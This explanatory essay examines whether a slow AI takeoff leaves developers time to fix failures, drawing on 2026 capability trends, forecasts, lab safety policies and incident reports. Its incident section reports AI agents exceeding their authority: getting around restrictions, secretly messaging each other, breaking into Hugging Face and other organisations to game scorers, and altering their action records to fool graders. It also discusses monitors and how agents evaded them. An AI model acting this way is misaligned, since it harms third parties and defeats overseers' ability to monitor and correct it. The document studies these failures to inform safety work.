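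Hacking is a realistic example. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's results on cyber tasks were above their earlier trend, while Epoch's index stayed close to its own.

Models have also moved ahead of trend in their ability to do long tasks without writing out their reasoning. This makes them harder to monitor, because developers can often check a model by reading what it writes as it works. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this ability ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). From data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected models to manage 30-minute tasks in this way by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra manages 15 to 40 minutes, at least three years ahead of their forecast. The estimate is loose because Astra solved nearly everything in their test, and the true figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour.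 Even eight minutes would be more than the seven that they thought models could exceed by 2028.

The time-to-fix argument therefore depends on the trends in each dangerous skill and in people's ability to detect it. A steady index is some evidence that models won't suddenly improve at everything, but much weaker evidence that they won't suddenly improve at a particular skill.

### How close the competitors are

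Between February 2024 and June 2026, a new model took the top place on Epoch's index 17 times, and the median record lasted about seven weeks. In eight of those cases OpenAI beat its own record, and in the other nine the lead passed from one company to another. OpenAI held the lead for about four fifths of the period, and Anthropic and Google held it for the rest.

The small gaps between the leading companies are better evidence of a multipolar takeoff. In mid-August 2026, eight developers had a model within 7.5 points of the record score, or about six months of progress at 14 points a year. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta) are American, and three (Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek) are Chinese. Each score is uncertain by around three points either way, so the order within the group means little. On a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Google overtook Anthropic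 in late October and Anthropic regained first place in November, as t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026) reports.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least caution under these conditions, because a leader with a small advantage could lose it by being careful. However, test scores don't measure how much computing power each company has or how many copies of a model it can run, so a company six months behind on the index could be much further behind in what it can do with its models. Six months could also become a decisive lead if progress sped up enough.

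### Models that the public does not see

Public indexes mostly cover models that outsiders can use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. If companies keep their best models to themselves, public data will understate how capable AI has become and may also misrepresent how fast it is improving.

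From August to October 2026, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic with access to internal data, staff interviews and the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the rate had risen from about 15 to about 29 points a year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research.

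Including unreleased models changes the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included.

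The doubling is still uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's doubts, including that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, which could mean Anthropic had been catching up or the other companies had tuned their earlier models to the tests. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

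Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said that outsiders struggle to get a good sense of the pace because most research happens inside the companies. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had already objected that the argument in an earlier Anthropic report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

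Secrecy can turn gradual progress inside a company into a sudden jump for everyone else. If a company improves its models by 29 points a year and releases nothing for six months, its next public model will be more than 14 points better than its last, which is a year of progress at the rate Epoch measured. The company's researchers could learn from each intermediate model, but regulators, competitors and users could not.

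People can miss AI progress even when it is public. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that the longest software tasks AI could complete half the time grew fourfold during 2025, from 41 minutes to almost three hours, while many people debated whether progress had stalled. The gains came in small steps and mostly in tools for programmers, which few journalists and policymakers use. OpenAI found that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. Gradual change may give society time to adapt, but with fewer obvious events to prompt people to start.

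### Forecasts of how fast takeoff will be

Large surveys of experts suggest that there is plenty of time before AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expects it in 2047. The definition of AGI was demanding, since AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute thinks recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

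Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For a milestone that sounds almost the same, machines being able to fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Both questions are about when AI reaches a milestone, which leaves open how quickly it would go from modest to overwhelming influence; a takeoff that began in 2045 could still last only eight months.

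The AI Futures Project forecasts the speed more directly, but it relies on a handful of authors and a model that depends on their judgement. Its forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. The project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By the end of 2025, it did not expect AI to write code autonomously until the early 2030s, or superintelligence until around 2034, according to *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought METR's horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

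Then METR published its findings about Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all six authors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than have a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will at least match top human experts at almost every cognitive task.

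Whether the trend points to a slow or a fast takeoff depends here on how people interpret one change in its slope. If AI's help with research gave a one-time boost and the pace stays at twice its old level, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the earlier rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures model gives four to five years of progress in 2027, with a chance of much more. Globaia notes that METR's findings fit both interpretations. Critics cited by Globaia think the real speedup may be only 1.2 to 1.5 times, in which case superintelligence would arrive around 2030.

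Christiano, whose test for a slow takeoff allowed for years of visible change, now expects very rapid progress very soon. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. Mowshowitz gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less than even odds and worries that some people are overreacting. Forecasters who move their dates by several years in either direction within twelve months are responding to evidence, but such large revisions also show that the evidence only weakly constrains the dates.

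Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, argued in early 2026 that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay complete social change. Such a delay is compatible with very fast technical progress. AI research could speed up within a few companies while hospitals, courts and factories took decades to adopt the results. Developers might then have little time to fix misalignment in the most advanced models, while gradual disempowerment could still happen over a long period elsewhere.

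Few surveys ask how a catastrophe would happen. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included takeover by a superintelligence, both of Christiano's scenarios from *What failure looks like*, war and misuse. Among the 75 researchers who replied, no scenario stood out as the most likely, and respondents had little confidence in their answers. So specialists took gradual loss of control seriously, alongside sudden takeover, before today's AI products existed. But the sample was small and came from one research community, and because the answers assume a catastrophe, they don't show how likely either route is overall.

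## Incident reports from 2026 on noticing and fixing failures

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems without anyone at either company intending it. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. The companies' reports on these break-ins and on some smaller failures are the most direct test so far of the time-to-fix claim, because many of them record when a failure began, when somebody noticed it and what changed afterwards.

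Most of the failures happened during training or testing, in environments meant to keep the agents off the internet. The developers had often left out safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do.

| Failure | Began | Noticed | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model gets around its restrictions | Undated | OpenAI, during limited use | Undated | Pause in access, then limited access |
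| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet | 12 May | An OpenAI team, about 26 May | 2 weeks | No shutdown until 5 July |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 5 days; 9 days | End of the test, withdrawal of the models, pause in some training |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April (earliest case) | Anthropic, 23–24 July | At least 12 weeks | Pause in hacking tests and some training |
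| An AI agent accesses an Australian Medicare portal | June | Report to the government, 10 September | At least 10 weeks | Report to the government |
| An OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | OpenAI, 20 September | Same day | Pause in training until 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority in internal tests | Undated | OpenAI, before release | Undated | No public release in October as planned |

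### A failure caught in limited use

The first case in the table fits the time-to-fix argument best. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. A small group of staff used it under monitoring and saw failures that the company's tests had missed. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal messaging system, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then published the results on a public website.

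Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle, so this failure appeared without warning once a model was persistent enough to keep trying. But that model was still too weak to do much harm with it, and the argument that slow takeoff protects against sudden takeover depends only on failures first appearing in models that weak.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

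The replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI already knew what could go wrong in those situations. The weeks of normal use are better evidence, though there were few of them. OpenAI also couldn't undo the publication. By the time it took the results down, other people competing on the same problem had seen the model's method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. This did no damage, but OpenAI couldn't have undone the publication of something dangerous either.

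OpenAI published this account on 20 July. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the attack on Hugging Face to behaviour in training runs where agents were supposed to work separately. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on a shared internal service, asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet, which was forbidden, and around that time an internal team observed both the messages and the internet access.

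A monitoring tool gave a second warning on 27 June. Responders traced the warning to a test of hacking ability and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed.

OpenAI only then took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

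Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

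Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July about agents inside OpenAI's own network led the company to discover that it was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realized this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

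About eight weeks had passed since the internal team's observation in May. A slower takeoff would not by itself have shortened this delay, because some of OpenAI's staff already had the information. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. The time-to-fix argument requires that people see failures, but even when they do, those who could stop a failure may never hear about it.

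The delay also gave the failure time to grow. The model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were still using the first message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication and elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training reinforced the cheating. Unlike a faulty machine that breaks in the same way each time, a model in training can learn from misbehaviour that nobody notices.

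Stopping the agents took longer than finding them. OpenAI ended the test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family. They stopped the remaining training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. On 19 July, the day before the test ended, agents running on a different internal model had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access.

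OpenAI thinks its current monitoring would have caught the attack. At the time, its monitors, which read the reasoning that models write as they work, covered many training runs but not these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the attack. An alert also isn't enough if staff let the test continue, as they did in June. Under a new OpenAI rule, staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

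### Break-ins that nobody was looking for

Anthropic might have taken longer to discover its own incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed the attack on 21 July. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and that Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day, staff had identified three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation, the earliest in April.

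Claude's task in the tests was to break into fictional companies, and its instructions said that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm. In one case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

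An automatic safeguard at the library that hosted this software removed it after about an hour, but the removal didn't lead anyone to trace the software to Anthropic. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Before July, Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests had finished. This seems to give little protection against rare failures. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of those runs at random and never missed a problem would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six slightly more often than not.

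Anthropic saw some hope in how the three models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, kept going. Mythos 5 recognised that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped, but only after breaking into a company. Anthropic warned against reading much into three isolated cases.

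The victim of an AI failure can also go a long time without being told about it. In June, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September, between 10 and 15 weeks later. The dates don't show how much of the delay was spent noticing the access and how much was spent investigating it or deciding whom to tell, but the distinction makes little difference to a government that needs to protect patients' records.

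### Looking for causes

Both companies put much of the blame on tasks that agents could not complete honestly. The test behind the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

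The agents' exact aim is less clear. OpenAI emphasises that they were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. OpenAI's post also describes this, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference affects the remedy. Hiding the solutions more carefully would do little to stop an agent that already has one and is trying to get it accepted. Training agents to stop when a task is impossible could help in both cases, and OpenAI has begun to do this.

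On 30 July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in its documentation for earlier models, so noticing them in one generation had not been enough to remove them from the next.

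Anthropic also tested whether cheating in training could cause this kind of behaviour. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that Anthropic knew were open to cheating, then placed the model in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. This is better evidence about a cause than a review of old records, because Anthropic changed the training and compared the results. But the targets were simulated, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating was the only cause of the real incidents.

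Some of Anthropic's earlier efforts are better evidence that developers can learn as they go. In February, its researchers noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. They discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits. The failure set them back less than a week, and it might have spread through the finished model if they had not caught it.

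By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it was thinking. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of those in use. Even after that, some flawed environments stayed in training because human reviewers wrongly dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms.

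The time-to-fix argument depends on whether fixes can keep up with new systems, and this is an example from one company. Anthropic chose to stop adding environments for a month, and this freeze let the checkers catch up. The general pace of AI progress would not have forced the company to do this.

### Pauses, repairs and new failures

The July attack led OpenAI to pause some of its model training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cited early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reported that it kept its largest planned runs on hold after that. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

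Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, training in higher-risk environments. By 31 August, the outside tests and most of the training had resumed under new rules, but some environments still needed a manual review. Anthropic now requires testers to state which systems are off limits and to monitor each run as it happens. An automatic monitor also blocks an action if an agent seems to be trying to leave its test environment.

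On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so better isolation would not have fully solved the problem.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training environment that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot. After the July attack, OpenAI had reduced the connections through which its models might get online but had kept some for purposes such as record-keeping, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The new failure resembled the July one but was much smaller, and OpenAI responded much faster, pausing the training of its most capable models at once.

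Around the same time, OpenAI reportedly shelved the October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results in internal tests. According to a Reuters report of 28 September, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, though it only announced this on 23 October. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company's most advanced models now train without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead.

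Before restarting, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the flaws and wrote that it had found no route online that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The exercise is good practice, but it showed that the repairs made after July had left serious weaknesses.

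According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside reviewers METR and Redwood announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified this.

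### How much time the companies had

An optimist can point out that every one of these failures was discovered while people could still recover from it. Agents copied data and took over servers, but the companies shut the agents down, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected systems. The agents wrote much of their reasoning in plain language, so investigators could read why they had done it. Both companies gave up weeks of work to make repairs. The response was also far quicker in September than in July, as one would expect if OpenAI was learning.

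The incidents offer some support for the idea that AI systems will try to deceive people before they are good at it. Agents on the message board researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the records it evaluated. As far as METR could tell, the agents wanted to fool the scorer. They discussed the plan at length where investigators could later read it.

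A pessimist could argue that luck played a large part in these discoveries. The agents crashed a service in July because they used it so heavily, and agents that used it less might not have caused an outage. OpenAI's investigators traced the attack to their own agents with the victim's help. Anthropic then found its incidents because OpenAI had published. If any of these steps had failed, the next discovery would probably have come later.

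The delays were short relative to the pace of AI progress, but not negligible. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 37% in the eight weeks between the first observation at OpenAI and the discovery of the attack. If it doubled every month, it would grow to about three and a half times its starting length in those eight weeks, and the agents that OpenAI stopped could be far more capable than the ones its staff first noticed. A slower takeoff would therefore make the same delay less dangerous.

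On balance, the incidents support a modest version of the claim that a slow takeoff gives developers time to fix failures. Developers can notice early failures, learn something about their causes and repair specific weaknesses. There is much less evidence that a repair will prevent the next failure of the same general kind. Agents reached the internet again a day after OpenAI resumed its tests in July, and another agent did so in September.

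This conclusion covers only models that people managed to stop. An agent that can take over a research cluster for a few hours is weak evidence about one that could keep control of the cluster and use it to disable the company's monitoring. One of the outside investigators gave a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

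### Failures missing from the reports

The number of reported incidents depends on how carefully people look. If companies report 20 incidents one year and 40 the next, failures may have doubled, or they may have stayed the same while companies went from catching 30% of them to catching 60%. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, most of it outside the few well-known cases. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

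Even the best independent account of the Hugging Face attack is incomplete. METR and Redwood's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unedited records. But OpenAI set the period they could examine, which left out both the first messages in May and the later break-in to its own research cluster. Platformer says little is known about what the agents did after they gained full control of that cluster. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

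Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to find in incident reports, because it can happen without any agent disobeying. A year without incidents would be good news about misbehaving agents, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how many decisions people still made for themselves.

The response to the 2026 incidents involves handing work to AI. The records of the Hugging Face attack were so long that METR's researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI uses AI to watch its agents and to search for weaknesses in its defences, and it eventually wants systems that can shut down a dangerous run without waiting for a person. This is reasonable because people are too slow to follow hundreds of agents at once, but it makes human oversight depend on AI. If staff gradually lost the ability to check the monitors' work, no single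 event would prompt an incident report.

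## Company policies and laws under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, but a company that pauses alone risks falling behind its rivals. Both companies have published policies on when they would hold back a dangerous model, and have since revised them. These revisions are a good place to look for signs that competition is weakening oversight.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

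Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

The May 2025 version kept this commitment. If a model in training proved as capable as one that required stronger security, Anthropic would "pause training" until it had implemented that security. As a last resort, it would withdraw a model from customers or delete its parameters. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival had crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would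 then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this reasoning about rivals central. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still recommends the stricter industry-wide measures, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

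Anthropic now commits to delaying in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress into one. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

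This leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, which could easily happen in a multipolar takeoff. In August 2026, eight developers were within about six months of the record on Epoch's index. If each of Anthropic's seven competitors independently had an 80% chance of taking adequate precautions, the chance that all seven did would be only 21%.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. Anthropic now states in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that its two commitments don't cover. But it's easier to hold a company to a promise than to an intention to consider pausing.

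Other changes strengthened oversight. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, submit it to outside reviewers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, can request such a review and has to approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic narrowed the group of employees who see the unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

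Anthropic also keeps revising its danger thresholds. In February, an AI met the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it could "significantly help" a team with expert support. Since May, it has had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is harder to meet. But the new threshold also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, whereas the old one required far more destructive weapons. Anthropic says the new wording fits the threat better, and nothing in the text suggests that competition was the reason.

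### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three main reasons: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would find it very hard to meet the requirements for more advanced models. The policy also describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others carried on with weak precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

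Anthropic was more direct in the press. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company told *Business Insider* that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Competition was therefore one of the stated reasons, but a company without rivals would have faced some of the same difficulties. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic also cites a RAND report according to which the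 highest level of security for model parameters is "currently not possible". A company without rivals could have waited for better tests and better security, though, and competition makes waiting harder.

Anthropic acknowledged that no responsible developer had yet paused and been overtaken by careless ones, but thought this likely enough to prepare for. It weakened its commitment because of what it expected rivals to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that blaming the change on competitive pressure is an oversimplification but doesn't seem wrong. He adds that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

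The announcement also contains some evidence against the time-to-fix claim. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could put in place alone. Two and a half years later, it concluded that government engagement was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable". This is one company's view, and it is mostly about the US federal government. By then, California, New York and the European Union had all begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks.

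Those laws drew on the companies' voluntary policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's first one within months of its release. Rivals can therefore copy each other's precautions as well as cut their own, at least while the precautions are affordable. Anthropic said that the safeguards it introduced in 2025 had come at a reasonable cost, but that later ones might not.

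### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

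OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The framework itself explains that such a release could make severe harm more likely whatever OpenAI did, and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this. It would also have to judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly admit to lowering them, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which could apply before a rival had crossed any threshold and did not require Anthropic to stay above the rival's standard.

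| Situation | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, since February 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay while the lead lasts | No release without safeguards |
| All close rivals are careful | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them | No release without safeguards |
| A close rival is careless | Pause, or lower the requirements | No commitment to delay | May lower requirements after the rival's release |

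If two companies both followed OpenAI's rule, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. But the least careful developer would determine how far everyone else could lower theirs. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks when several companies apply it. Suppose one careless release creates a 10% chance of disaster, and every other developer that relaxes its safeguards adds one percentage point. Each could reasonably call its own contribution small, but if seven of them relaxed their safeguards, the total would be 17%.

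On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but by the time it announced the rewrite, it had concluded that Astra might have reached that level in hacking.

OpenAI did adopt a demanding safeguard at the same time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, its most capable training runs now need a form of monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power. That is a real disadvantage in a race, but not a huge one. Anthropic's 2025 policy cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, 20% is less than seven weeks of growth, so OpenAI's decision is weak evidence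 about whether a company would accept a delay of a year.

### Promises and practice

These policies are good evidence of what companies have promised and what reasons they are willing to give in public, but much poorer evidence of how companies behave. Anthropic's two commitments to delay depend only on its competitors, not on security incidents, yet it paused some of its training after the break-ins of 2026. A company could also adopt a stricter policy and then ignore it.

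Even a clear policy can leave a decision open. Under the July version of Anthropic's policy, a model can count as highly capable if AI progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate reached without much help from AI, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI and seems likely to continue. METR estimated that the pace of progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is very close to this threshold, and the estimate's uncertainty range includes values above and below it.

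It is even harder to tell what the companies would have promised without rivals, because nobody can compare Anthropic with a similar company that had no competitors at the frontier. The texts show that both companies consider competition a legitimate reason to do less. This is an important part of the erosion claim, but the texts don't show how much less either company has done because of competition.

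### Calls for restraint, an accord and a delay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to letting in evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This fits Anthropic's new policy, since letting in evaluators need not slow a company down much, whereas the steps that would slow it down depend on other companies and countries.

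Evaluators have since reported from inside both companies, though some of this work began before the pledges. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, which is the kind of problem outside evaluators are useful for catching. But Anthropic's redactions and the unverified repairs at OpenAI show that companies that let evaluators in can still control much of what everyone else learns.

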